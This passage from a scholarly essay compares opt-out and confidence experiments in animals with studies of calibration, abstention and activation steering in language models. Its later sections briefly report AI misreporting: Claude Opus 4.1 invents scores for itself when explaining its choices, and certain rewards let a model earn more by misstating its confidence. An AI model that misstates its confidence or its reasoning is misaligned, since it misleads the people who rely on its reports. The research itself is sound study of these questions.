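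Natua meets this definition easily, and so does the invented animal with a flat line and two slopes. Hampton intends this, since he says that meeting the requirements doesn't reveal the mechanism. A student who spends more time on the longest chapters also qualifies, although anyone else could judge their length just as well.

Hampton sketches three ways a monkey might use introspection to assess its memory before a test. It might detect only that a memory is present, call up an image of the sample and judge how vivid it is, or remember the whole episode of seeing the sample. Carruthers's rule about what was on the screen fits the second possibility well but the first poorly, because detecting that a memory is present would give the monkey information only about its memory. The 2001 experiment is compatible with all three.

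Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti dismissed this debate and considered the concept of metacognition ill-defined. In a passage quoted by Smith and colleagues, they attribute the animals' performance to "familiar learning principles", without invoking metacognition. They had already published *Metacognition: A problem not a process* in 2007. They have a point, because saying that a monkey declined a trial by metacognition identifies the behavior to be explained but not its mechanism.

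In their own model, however, the animal has a graded expectation of the outcome of each answer at every percept. The first-order debate is about just this kind of quantity.

### Is a learned payoff already a credence?

In the earlier example, the learned payoff for answering High at a percept of 0.5 was 0.67 of a reward, and the probability that High was correct was also 0.67, so an animal that had stored only the payoff would behave as if it had the right degree of belief. Goldsmith and Koriat point out a similar overlap in signal detection theory, which generally treats the strength of a memory and confidence in it as one quantity.

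The payoff and the probability match only because a correct answer was worth 1 and an error had no penalty. With a penalty of 3 for an error, the payoff would be 0.67 − 0.33 × 3 = −0.32, while the probability would still be 0.67. The probability also can't be recovered from a stored payoff, because the payoff combines how likely an outcome is with how much the animal wants it. A payoff of 0.67 could come from a 67 percent chance of one fish, a 33.5 percent chance of two, or the certainty of two-thirds of a fish.

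An experimenter could separate metacognition from a mere degree of belief by changing what the animal wants. Suppose a dolphin earns herring for correct High answers and squid for correct Low answers, and likes both equally. The trainer then lets it eat herring outside the task until a herring is worth only 0.2 to it.

| Tone | Chance it is High | Herring worth 1: High / Low | Herring worth 0.2: High / Low | Best answer after the meal |
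|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly high | 98% | 0.98 / 0.02 | 0.20 / 0.02 | High |
| Ambiguous | 67% | 0.67 / 0.33 | 0.13 / 0.33 | Low |

If a dolphin has a degree of belief about the tone, it should immediately switch to Low on the ambiguous tone and keep answering High on the clear one. If it has only stored payoffs, it would keep answering High to both until it had received enough unwanted herring to change those payoffs.

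The dolphin could also pass by learning how often the High paddle brings herring. This expectation is closer to a credence because it keeps probability separate from value, but it may still guide only one action. A belief that the tone was High should also affect other decisions. If the dolphin has learned from clear tones that a High tone means food behind the north gate, an ambiguous tone should make it more willing to look there, but not if it has to give up much to do so.

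The dolphin should also change its mind when it gets new evidence. Suppose a light comes on after 80 percent of High tones and 20 percent of Low tones, and the dolphin has learned this only by watching, with no paddles available. Declining is worth 0.75 and the herring is again worth 1, so the dolphin declines the ambiguous tone.

If the light comes on, the odds that the tone was High quadruple from about 2 to 1 to about 8 to 1, a probability of 89 percent, so the dolphin should answer High. If the light stays off, the chance of High falls to 34 percent and the chance of Low rises to 66 percent, so the dolphin should still decline.

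A dolphin that averaged what it had learned about the tone (0.67) and the light (0.80) would arrive at about 0.74 and decline even with the light on. A dolphin that added the two influences might answer correctly, so this test doesn't exclude every learning rule. The test would be more convincing if the light also changed how the dolphin searched at the gates the first time the light appeared there, because a single belief about the tone would produce both changes, while separate learned values would each need training.

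An older objection is that ascribing beliefs to animals requires saying specifically what they believe, which no one can justify. Starzak and Newen criticize two versions of this argument, by Donald Davidson and Stephen Stich. The dolphin's 0.67 degree of belief, for example, might be about the tone or only about the paddle. The tests would help to decide between these, because a belief about the paddle would not help the dolphin at the gates.

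No animal has faced all of these tests together. The apes that adjusted to changed payoffs and odds could see both in front of them.

### Four hypotheses and how to tell them apart

The distinction between a degree of belief and a metacognitive judgment is the hardest to test. O'Neill (2025) suggests that judging one's own confidence involves questions about oneself, such as whether one could perceive the stimulus if it appeared again. An animal that represented its own confidence could also learn that its confidence was misleading, and apply that lesson to things it had never been wrong about.

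Suppose a monkey normally bets high on 80 percent of its strong impressions and 40 percent of its weak ones. An experimenter then gives it a picture task in which strong impressions are wrong as often as weak ones, until it bets high on 60 percent of both. The next task uses tones. If the monkey has learned only about pictures, it should return to 80 and 40 percent. If it has learned about its own impressions, it should start at 60 percent for both. A general loss of willingness to bet wouldn't make the two rates equal, because the monkey would still bet high more often on strong impressions.

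However, an animal could also produce this result if it had learned to attach a value to the strength of an impression. The result would therefore support a metacognitive judgment only in an animal that had already passed the tests for a degree of belief. Even then, Carruthers might call it model-free metacognition at most.

| Hypothesis | What guides the choice to decline | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
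| Stimulus-bound value | What each response has earned with this particular stimulus | Declining follows past outcomes for each stimulus, and the animal has to learn again when the stimuli change |
| Generalized learned value | Payoffs learned elsewhere that spread to similar stimuli, to a general tendency to decline, or to an internal cue such as memory strength | The animal declines the hard trials of a new task before it has experienced any outcomes there, but adjusts to new payoffs only through further outcomes |
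| First-order credence | A degree of belief about the world, combined with what the animal wants now | The animal adjusts on the first trials after its wants or the evidence change, and the same belief guides a different kind of decision |
| Metacognitive judgment | An estimate that the animal represents as a state of its own | The animal passes the tests for a credence, and after learning that its strong impressions mislead it in one task, it trusts them less in an unrelated one |

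## What would the same controls require of evidence from language models?

A language model that answers some questions and replies "I don't know" to others raises the same problem as Natua, because training alone may have taught it which questions to decline. An experimenter testing for a credence must first know what the training rewarded.

### The counterpart of food and timeouts

Developers train a language model in at least two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a huge amount of text. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the model to make the token that came next more probable.

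Pretraining rewards calibration directly. The penalty for each prediction, the cross-entropy loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. Suppose that only two tokens can follow a certain phrase, and the first follows it 70 percent of the time. A model that gives the first token a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of −0.7 × ln 0.9 − 0.3 × ln 0.1 = 0.76. A model that gives it 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61, the lowest possible. The loss therefore depends on the probability the model gives, whereas Natua's food and timeouts depended only on which paddle he touched.

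Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extend this argument to whole outputs in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If a model put too much or too little probability on the outputs it treats as likely, rescaling those probabilities would lower its loss, so training should remove the mismatch. Their proof covers only a single threshold between likely and unlikely outputs, so it establishes less than calibration at every probability level. They also reprint OpenAI's results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after the later stage of training.

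Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found good calibration in pretrained models at the AI company Anthropic. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that the largest models gave to the option letters closely matched how often each option was correct. Calibration got worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which the models chose too rarely.

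The models had to generalize because the test questions didn't just repeat training text, but Le Pelley's associative learner also generalized, from easy stimuli to hard ones. Kadavath and colleagues describe pretraining as a form of human imitation, and their analysis doesn't separate what is true from what people say. Pretraining should produce calibrated token probabilities whether or not the models have credences.

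The second stage, post-training, can have the opposite effect. Developers often give a model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a model with a 20 percent chance of being right earns 0.2 on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that this kind of reward will make models overconfident. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, which can have a similar effect.

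Public tests of models encourage guessing too. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers compete on benchmark scores, so they have reason to prefer the version of a model that guesses, even though the scores aren't training rewards.

The animals' training made it worthwhile to decline a trial, whereas rewarding a language model only for correct answers discourages it from abstaining. If a model whose post-training used only such rewards still abstained sensibly, the rewards would be unlikely to explain why.

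Other rewards are designed to teach calibration. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a score for the model's stated confidence to the reward for a correct answer. One common choice is to subtract the Brier score, the squared difference between the confidence q and the outcome, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The model earns 1 − (1 − q)² when it is right and −q² when it is wrong. If it is right 70 percent of the time, it earns 0.49 on average by stating 70 percent, 0.45 by stating 50 percent and 0.40 by claiming certainty. A scoring rule is called proper when stating the accurate figure earns the most on average.

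Researchers have since developed several versions. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a logarithmic score, and *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a form of the Brier score to the probabilities of tokens that express confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence that a model expresses while it reasons. According to *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), some recent rewards are not proper scoring rules, so a model may get a higher reward by misstating its confidence.

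Calibration training rewards a model for saying "70 percent" about answers that are right 70 percent of the time. If the model then does this on similar questions, that shows the training worked. To get evidence that the model has a credence, an experimenter has to test it in situations less like its training.

### Reports, repeated answers and token probabilities

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, conclude that most researchers who say a model is 75 percent confident mean it literally, as a claim about a mental state that combines with goals to cause behavior. They find it plausible that models have such states but consider the evidence inconclusive. They also doubt that the three usual ways of measuring a model's confidence would detect such a state if it existed.

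The simplest way to measure a language model's confidence is to ask how confident it is. Models generate their words partly at random, so the same model may report 95 percent one time and 80 percent the next. An experimenter can ask many times and look at the spread of replies, as Keeling and Street recognize, so this randomness is by itself a weak objection to the method.

Imitation is a bigger problem. Stephanie Lin and colleagues warn that a model could be calibrated "by simply imitating a calibrated individual". Suppose the training text includes writing by a trivia expert who is sure about capital cities and hesitant about minor treaties. A model that reproduces the expert's phrases will be well calibrated as long as its knowledge resembles the expert's, but its expressions of doubt would follow the expert's record rather than its own.

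Stated confidence ratings may also be less graded than they look. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which more than 75 percent of the ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three values. People round their estimates too, so a more finely graded internal state could still underlie the ratings, but the ratings provide only limited evidence about it.

Another measure is consistency. If a model names the same director in 95 of 100 separate replies, researchers may infer that it is about 95 percent confident. But the user can change how random the replies are with a setting called temperature. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2 at the standard temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the first answer appears in about 94 of 100 replies, and at a temperature of 2, in about 67. Other settings exclude unlikely tokens,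 which could make all 100 replies the same.

A user's choice of sampling settings can't change what the model believes. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1 and excluding no tokens, so that the probabilities match those the model learned. They still see no established reason why the frequency of an answer should match the model's credence in it.

With two possible answers, temperature changes how consistently a model answers each question, but not which questions it answers more consistently. Kadavath and colleagues also found that models trained by reinforcement learning from human ratings looked badly calibrated, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three sets of questions. So the training seems to have exaggerated the differences between probabilities without destroying the information in them. An opt-out task depends mainly on that information,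 because it tests whether a model can pick out the questions it is likely to get wrong.

Researchers can also read the token probabilities directly, for example by asking whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club* and recording the probability of "Yes". Keeling and Street object that these probabilities apply to tokens, while credences apply to propositions. "Sure" and "absolutely" also mean yes, so an experimenter could add their probabilities to that of "Yes". But the model may give probability to "probably" or "unlikely" too, and there is no obvious way to combine a 70 percent chance of saying "Yes" with a 12 percent chance of saying "probably". The probabilities can also change when the experimenter rephrases the question.

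Response competition, an associative explanation for the animal results, could also explain selective abstention in language models. The probability of an answer token is the model's tendency to produce that answer, which makes it a close counterpart of response strength. "I don't know" competes with the answers for the same probability, so a model with a constant tendency to abstain could still abstain more often when its tendency to give any particular answer is weak.

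Suppose a language model gives each possible reply a score, raises e to the power of that score, and divides each result by their total to get probabilities. "I don't know" always scores 2. On an easy question, one answer scores 5 and the rest are negligible, so the model abstains about 5 percent of the time. On a hard question, four answers score 1 each, so the model abstains about 40 percent of the time and gives each answer about 15 percent of the time. "I don't know" is now the most likely reply, even though its score hasn't changed.

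Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, compare token probabilities with implicit signs of confidence in animals, such as how long a rat waits for a reward. They report that token probabilities usually separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. The comparison with rats is less convincing, because waiting is a second action that uses up the rat's time, whereas the token probability is part of how the model chooses its answer.

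None of these measures requires the model to act on its confidence when something is at stake. A credence should combine with goals to guide behavior, so an experimenter should change the goals and see whether the behavior changes appropriately. Opt-out tasks allow this test, provided they include the controls from the animal experiments.

### Seven requirements

| Control used with animals | Requirement for a language model | What could still explain success |
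|---|---|---|
| Memory tests in which no picture was harder than the others | Hold surface signs of difficulty constant, or measure how well they predict abstention | Signs of difficulty that the experimenter didn't think of |
| New stimuli and tasks | Use a domain in which developers gave the model no confidence or abstention training | Training in other domains that generalizes |
| Deferred feedback | Put no information in the prompt about which answers were right | Habits from earlier training |
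| A choice made before the test appeared | Have the model decide whether to answer before it sees the options | Competition among answers that the model produces internally |
| Transfer to new tasks and responses | Change both the subject and the way the model answers or abstains | A general habit of abstaining when no answer is strong |
| Changed rewards | Change the payoffs by instruction, without practice trials | A learned link between talk of penalties and caution |
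| Silencing or disturbing part of the brain | Alter internal activations and test several kinds of decision | A change in the tendency to abstain, not in confidence |

Surface signs of difficulty are hard to control for because almost any feature of a question can be one. Questions about obscure people, exact dates and long calculations are hard for most models. A model could abstain from such questions without using any information about its own knowledge, just as an animal might avoid fields of medium density.

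Kadavath and colleagues trained language models to estimate, before answering a question, the probability that they knew the answer. For each trivia question, the researchers sampled 30 answers from the model and used the share that was correct as the training target. The estimates worked well on new trivia questions, but the researchers recognized that the model might have learned how hard questions are in general instead of what it knew itself.

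One test compared two models of the same size and design that had been trained on different text. On questions that only model A answered correctly, A's average estimate of its chance of being correct was 46.3 percent, compared with 40.8 percent on questions that only model B answered correctly. B's average was 47.7 percent on the questions only it answered correctly and 40.9 percent on A's. Each model's estimates therefore reflected something about that model, but the difference was only about 6 points.

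They also trained each model to predict what the other knew. Model B learned to predict A's successes as well as A did, while A was slightly worse than B at predicting B's. This resembles Hampton's test of whether a friend can judge what a psychologist knows as well as the psychologist can. If an outside model with the same information does equally well, the model's own estimates give no evidence that it has privileged access to its own state. The comparison doesn't rule out that the model has a credence, since another model could have similar beliefs about the same questions.

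These estimates fail the requirement that confidence not be trained, because the researchers trained them on trivia. Their transfer to other tasks is therefore more informative. The researchers measured how often the estimate was higher for a question the model usually got right than for one it usually got wrong, which would happen 50 percent of the time by chance. After training on trivia alone, the figure was 93 percent for arithmetic but only 61 percent for completing stories. The estimates were often poorly calibrated on the new tasks.

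The rule about feedback matters because language models can learn from examples in the prompt. When Kadavath and colleagues asked a model whether its own answer was true, its probabilities were poorly calibrated without examples and much better calibrated after 20 examples labeled with the correct verdicts. But those examples also gave the model immediate feedback. A stricter test would present each question in a new conversation, without examples or verdicts.

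Requiring the choice before the answer options appear is a weaker control for models than it was for Hampton's monkeys. A model that has read a question may already have produced candidate answers internally, much as Foote and Crystal's rats had already heard the noise when they chose whether to take the test. An experimenter can make direct competition between those answers and abstention less likely by replacing "I don't know" with a different kind of choice. For example, the model could use arbitrary labels to assign each question either to itself or to another system with a known success rate.

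Activation steering needs the same controls as the brain experiments. A steering vector might only make the model say "I don't know" more often, so the experimenter should check whether steering changes how well abstention separates questions the model would get right from those it would get wrong. Random vectors of the same size could serve the same purpose as the saline injections.

A more direct test would steer the model to be more confident of one claim and then examine several decisions that depend on it. The model should become more likely to bet on the claim, less likely to pay to look it up, and more likely to use it in a plan. If steering changed only how the model described its confidence, the vector probably affected just its way of speaking.

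### The same questions with two penalties

Suppose a model earns 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining. It loses 1 point for an error in one condition and 3 points in the other. To maximize its expected score, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 0.5 in the first condition and 0.75 in the second.

The questions should be open-ended or have at least three options, because a penalty of 1 never makes abstaining worthwhile when there are only two. This example uses 100 questions at each of four difficulty levels. The model with a fixed habit has learned to abstain whenever its chance of being right is below 70 percent.

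| Chance of being right | Average score for answering, penalty 1 | Average score for answering, penalty 3 | Model that follows the payoffs | Model with a fixed habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.80 | Answers in both | Answers in both |
| 85% | 0.70 | 0.40 | Answers in both | Answers in both |
| 60% | 0.20 | −0.60 | Answers at 1, abstains at 3 | Abstains in both |
| 30% | −0.40 | −1.80 | Abstains in both | Abstains in both |

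With a penalty of 3, both models make the same choices and score 120 points. An experimenter who tested only that condition might conclude that the model with the fixed habit was weighing its chances against the stakes. With a penalty of 1, that model still abstains from the questions it would get right 60 percent of the time, so it scores 160 points while the other model scores 180. Only questions with a chance of success between 50 and 75 percent distinguish the two models, so a set of only very easy and nearly impossible questions could not tell them apart.

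*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) scores question-answering products with a penalty of 4 for each error, which puts the confidence cutoff for answering at 80 percent, without telling the products about the penalty. This is a sensible way to measure how cautious a product normally is, but it can't show whether the product would become more or less cautious if the stakes changed.

Kalai and colleagues propose a prompt that tells the model to answer only if its confidence is above a target t and states a penalty of t/(1 − t) for errors, which is the payoff rule in another form. This is a good way to make evaluations fairer, but to test for a credence it would be better to state only the payoffs, so that the model has to work out the cutoff itself.

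The experimenter also has to estimate the model's chance of being right. A better method than asking the same question repeatedly is to group questions by a separate measure, such as token probability, and find the model's accuracy in each group when it has to answer. The measure can be useful for grouping even if it isn't a credence. Repetition isn't enough because a model might give the same wrong answer 30 times, even though 70 percent confidence was reasonable given what it had learned.

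An overconfident model could have credences and still miss the predicted cutoffs. A model that is 80 percent confident on questions it gets right only 60 percent of the time would answer them even with a penalty of 3. Its cutoff should still move when the penalty changes. As Goldsmith and Koriat argued about the animals, the experimenter has to separate how well the model monitors its accuracy from how it uses the result.

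As with animals, response competition could still produce a shift in the right direction if a larger penalty strengthened the general tendency to abstain. Two more conditions would test this because both keep the cutoff at 75 percent.

In one of these conditions, the experimenter doubles every payoff, so a correct answer earns 2 points and an error loses 6. A model that reacts to the size of the penalty should abstain more than it did when the penalty was 3, while one that follows the payoffs should make the same choices. In the other condition, a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 1, and abstaining earns half a point. The cutoff is again (0.5 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.75, although the penalty is as small as in the original condition.

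A model's training could prepare it for these variations too. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a reward for stated confidence by averaging over many levels of risk, withholding the model's answer whenever its confidence falls below the chosen level. A model trained this way might pass the payoff test because it had learned to adjust its abstention to the stakes. The test is more informative for a model whose training never linked the two.

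A model could still pass the payoff test by imitation. It could calculate the correct confidence cutoff and compare it with a confidence figure copied from how people talk about similar questions. Ruling this out requires testing the model on questions where its abilities differ from people's.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An animal researcher can usually list the tasks and rewards a subject has had in the laboratory. Crystal and Foote, for example, could identify the earlier training that led the monkeys to tend to move a joystick downward. No one can inspect a language model's whole training history, and companies may keep much of it private. *Narrow Decision Models* mentions Jev, a model that TypeSafe trained with what it calls reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions. TypeSafe hasn't published the details, so an outside experimenter can't be sure that such a model has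 had no confidence training in a given domain.

A monkey learns the penalty for an error through conditioning, by sitting through timeouts, but a model can respond to a new penalty after one sentence of instruction. The experimenter can therefore change the stakes without training the model on them. However, the model's training data may include similar choices, because several exams deduct points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues list the older American SAT and India's engineering and medical entrance exams among them. The model could have learned how to respond from advice to students on when to guess.

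Losing a point also has no effect on the model outside the task, whereas a timeout deprives a monkey of food. An experimenter can ask whether a state in the model combines with an assigned goal to produce sensible choices. But the choices alone won't show whether following an assigned goal is enough for the kind of mental state that Keeling and Street describe.

The greatest difference is that text contains people's descriptions of difficulty. People write that they can never remember a certain date, that a theorem is hard or that no one knows where a ruler was born. Natua had to discover for himself which tones were hard, but a model can learn from such remarks which questions call for doubt without ever making an error on them. Removing all feedback on the model's own answers therefore doesn't remove this source of information about difficulty.

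One way to test for imitation is to ask questions that are easy for people but hard for the model. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the correct answer is 1. The model receives words as tokens rather than separate letters, which makes counting letters harder. A model that imitated a calibrated person would be confident, because nearly every literate person can count the letters, while a model sensitive to its own accuracy should often abstain.

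Experimenters would now need less familiar examples, because people have written widely about this weakness and newer models may have learned from those descriptions. They could also test the reverse case, using questions that most people find hard but the model reliably answers correctly. A model that only imitates people should abstain too often on these questions.

When a monkey declines a trial, experimenters can't find out what it would have answered. With a model, they can ask the same question twice from the same starting point, once with the option to abstain and once without. This gives a direct estimate of how many of the declined questions the model would have got wrong. The model's internal state won't be identical because the two prompts differ slightly, but the match is far closer than between two trials with a monkey.

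Experimenters can also completely prevent a language model from learning during the test. If its parameters stay fixed and each question starts a new conversation, the outcome of one trial can't affect the next. Deferred feedback in the animal experiments only made such learning difficult.

Researchers can also compare a model before and after post-training. Liu and colleagues describe a comparison of Llama 3 models in which post-training slightly reduced how efficiently confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, especially in science. They consider the general effect of post-training still unclear.

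Researchers can experimentally vary a language model's reinforcement history. They could make two copies of one pretrained model, reward one only for correct answers and the other for calibrated confidence on history questions, and then test both on chemistry with new payoffs. If only the second abstained sensibly, its success would probably have come from the confidence training. If both did equally well, the confidence training would not be needed to explain the behavior. To test for imitation, researchers could pretrain another model on text without people's expressions of doubt or remarks about difficulty, though this would cost much more. That model would still have learned from next-token prediction, which rewards calibrated probabilities whatever the text is about.

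## What have opt-out experiments on language models found?

Language models are trained on so much human writing about doubt that their statements about their own confidence are hard to interpret. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) therefore uses a method from animal research and judges models by their choices. In the Delegate Game, a model sees a question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate. The goal is for the team to answer as many questions correctly as possible.

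### Passing questions to a teammate

The prompt opens with a record of 50 earlier questions, which shows the model's own answers and how often its teammate was right. The record omits the teammate's answers and doesn't mark which of the model's were right, so the model can estimate its teammate's accuracy but gets no feedback on its own.

If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected score from passing a question is the teammate's chance of getting it right. By the payoff rule, the model should answer only when its own chance is higher. Suppose a model has a 95 percent chance of being right on each of 40 questions and a 20 percent chance on each of another 60. Alone, it gets about 38 + 12 = 50 right, the same as a teammate that is right half the time. If the model answers the 40 questions it is likely to get right and passes the other 60, the team gets about 38 + 30 = 68. If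 it passes questions at random, the team still gets about 50.

Ackerman tested 17 models on 447 science questions and 500 questions about obscure facts, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its team's score above what each player would have got alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

A model can fall short of that standard and still choose somewhat selectively. To measure this, Ackerman first had each model answer all the questions without a teammate, then checked whether it later kept the ones it had got right. The analysis controlled for surface signs of difficulty: the question's topic, answer type, length, share of non-letter characters, and human difficulty ratings. For some models, it also controlled for the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer.

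The result is a partial correlation, which measures how closely two things are related after removing the influence of other variables. Many models had a positive partial correlation between being right and keeping the question, but none exceeded 0.3, which would account for only about 9 percent of the remaining variation in a model's choices. Few models showed the effect on all four sets of questions.

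Correctness is a crude measure of confidence because a model can guess the right answer. Ackerman therefore also used entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. With four options, entropy is 2 bits if all are equally likely and about 0.24 bits if one gets 97 percent and the others 1 percent each. Models tended to keep questions on which their entropy had been low. After the same controls, this relationship reached nearly 0.5 in the best model.

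Response competition could also produce this result, because one answer is much stronger than the others when entropy is low. In a variant designed to prevent this, the model first chose only whether to answer or delegate. If it chose to answer, it saw the question again and answered it. Ackerman tested selected models this way, and they generally still chose to answer the questions on which they had been more certain, but the effect was smaller. Direct competition between response tokens therefore can't be the whole explanation, although answers could still compete inside the model before it chooses.

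### Cues that pointed the wrong way

Surface cues often predicted a model's choices as well as its own entropy or correctness did. The models also frequently misused these cues: nearly 30 percent of those that significantly predicted delegation marked questions on which the model did better than average. For example, several models tended to delegate questions that called for a number, although they were relatively good at answering them.

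Imitating people would produce this kind of mistake, since people find exact numbers hard to remember. As with the monkeys that bet more on clear pictures, the error reveals a cue that would have been hidden if the choices had been accurate.

Ackerman compared the Delegate Game with simpler methods. When models only rated their confidence, their ratings depended more on surface cues than their delegation choices did. In a game without a teammate, a right answer gained a point, a wrong one lost a point, and passing earned nothing. The results were broadly similar, but the models' estimates of what people would know predicted their choices better than in the Delegate Game. Comparing itself with a particular teammate may therefore make a model rely less on what people in general find difficult.

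Nearly all the models responded to changed payoffs by delegating more when the teammate was better, but this overall increase could come from a stronger general tendency to delegate. Some models hardly delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record. OpenAI's models were usually biased toward answering, GPT-5 most of all, and Ackerman suggests that post-training may have instilled this bias. Under Goldsmith and Koriat's distinction between monitoring and control, a model with this bias could still monitor its accuracy well.

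Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes explained its choices when the prompt allowed it. In these explanations, it tracked the teammate's score fairly well but invented scores for itself, 22 percent in one and 64 percent in another. Its explanations therefore add little to the evidence from its choices.

### A second chance at the same question

Ackerman's other experiment, the Second Chance Game, tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model receives a question it has answered before, without its earlier answer. The prompt states, truthfully or not, that the earlier answer was wrong and requests a new one. To do well, the model has to work out what it would have answered and then give a different answer.

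Models sometimes change their answers just because a prompt's wording has changed, so for comparison Ackerman told them that their earlier response had been lost and asked them to choose again. Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong than when told the response had been lost, but even the best achieved only about half the possible increase.

A model could also change its answer by picking at random, choosing something implausible or making its choices noisier. Ackerman looked for signs of each strategy in the models that returned token probabilities. He ruled out all three as explanations on both sets of multiple-choice questions only for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. When these models changed their answer, they tended to pick what had been their second choice.

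A simpler explanation, still not ruled out, is that the message "you were wrong" weakens whichever answer is currently strongest by a fixed amount, say 1 point. If the top two answers have strengths of 3 and 2.5, the second now wins by 2.5 to 2, but if they have strengths of 5 and 1, the first still wins by 4 to 1. The model would usually switch to its second choice, and would switch more often when it had been unsure. Ackerman found both patterns but considered the higher switching rate under uncertainty puzzling, because a model should be best at avoiding its original answer when it is sure what that answer would have been.

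### Confidence first, abstention later

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues went further by intervening inside a model in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026). Their study had four phases and used 1,000 four-option questions about obscure facts. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, but left out a 70B Llama model because it abstained only 4 percent of the time.

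In Phase 1, the models had to answer every question. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave its chosen option, then used 1,000 other questions to rescale these probabilities to match accuracy as closely as possible. The calibration was therefore partly a result of the rescaling, but the models' own probabilities indicated which answers were more likely to be right. GPT-4o's confidence was higher for the right answer in about 75 percent of pairs containing one right and one wrong answer.

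Phase 2 added abstaining as a fifth option. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 percent of the questions. It answered 69.1 percent of the rest correctly, compared with 63.7 percent of all the questions when it had to answer every one.

GPT-4o answered 637 of the 1,000 questions correctly in Phase 1, and 300 of the 434 it chose to answer in Phase 2. If it was equally accurate on those 434 in both phases, it got 337 of the other 566 right in Phase 1, or about 60 percent. On that assumption, it could have correctly answered most of the questions it declined, and was only moderately good at identifying the ones it would miss.

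The instructions probably encouraged this caution. They said that it was better to be safe than sorry and that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. Choosing the fifth option could therefore mean "none of these looks right" rather than "I don't know". This makes it somewhat like the capuchins' "middle" response, which was an extra answer about the stimulus.

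Confidence from Phase 1 still predicted abstention better than the alternatives did. For GPT-4o, an increase of 0.1 in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. The researchers compared confidence with three other predictors:

- the question's difficulty, measured by GPT-4o's accuracy over 20 runs with the options in different positions
- how closely the question matched text retrieved from Wikipedia
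- the question's content, summarized by ten numbers from a program that represents sentences by their meaning

When one statistical model included all the predictors, confidence had a standardized effect of 0.99, about ten times that of any other predictor. This is good evidence that GPT-4o didn't simply abstain on questions that were hard on average. The control for content was weaker, because the ten numbers captured only 23 percent of the variation in the sentence representations. Some surface cues could have been in the remaining variation or in the answer options, which this control didn't cover.

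Even the full statistical model left most of the variation in GPT-4o's choices unexplained. Its pseudo-R², a measure of fit that is 0 when the predictors don't help, was 0.139.

### Did steering change confidence or caution?

In Phase 3, Kumaran and colleagues used activation steering on Gemma. They took 50 trials that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 on which it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which it barely did. They subtracted the second group's average activations from the first group's to get a steering vector, then added or subtracted that vector while Gemma worked on 500 other questions.

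Averaged over the 11 layers where steering was most effective, Gemma abstained on 66.5 percent of questions when steered most strongly toward low confidence, 7.0 percent when steered most strongly toward high confidence, and about 28 percent without steering. Steering merely confusing the model is an unlikely explanation, because steering in opposite directions had opposite effects. However, the researchers did not test random vectors of the same size for comparison.

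The main problem is that they chose the trials for the vector by ranking them on the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining. In the high group, these probabilities averaged 0.64 and 0.12, a margin of 0.52. In the low group, the averages were 0.29 and 0.27, a margin of 0.02. Of the 0.50 difference between the margins, 0.35 came from the probability of the best answer and 0.15 from the probability of abstaining. The vector may therefore reflect confidence in the answer, a tendency to abstain, or both.

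We can't tell from accuracy which of these mattered. As steering raised the share of questions Gemma answered from 33.5 to 93 percent, its accuracy on those questions fell from 59.2 to 53.7 percent. Lowering the flat line in the response-competition model would have the same effect, because Gemma would then answer questions it had been too unsure to answer before. The experiment that silenced the pulvinar in monkeys left the same question unresolved.

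Kumaran and colleagues used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They attributed 67.1 percent of steering's effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the answers, and 26.2 percent to a change in the rule that links confidence to abstention. The first share rose to 71.0 percent when they controlled for question difficulty, so the result doesn't depend on differences in how steering worked on easy and hard questions.

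But the measure of shifting confidence is the change in the best answer's probability minus the change in the probability of abstaining. Gemma always gave its most probable reply, so it abstained whenever abstaining was more probable than the best answer. The analysis therefore largely explains Gemma's choice using the two probabilities that determined it.

A change in only the tendency to abstain would also look like a shift in confidence. Without steering, the best answer had an average probability of 0.37 and abstaining had 0.25. If steering only doubled the odds of abstaining, from 1:3 to 2:3, the probability of abstaining would rise to 0.40. Since the probabilities have to add up to 1, the best answer would fall to 0.30. That drop would count as a loss of confidence in the analysis, even though Gemma's preferences among the four answers hadn't changed.

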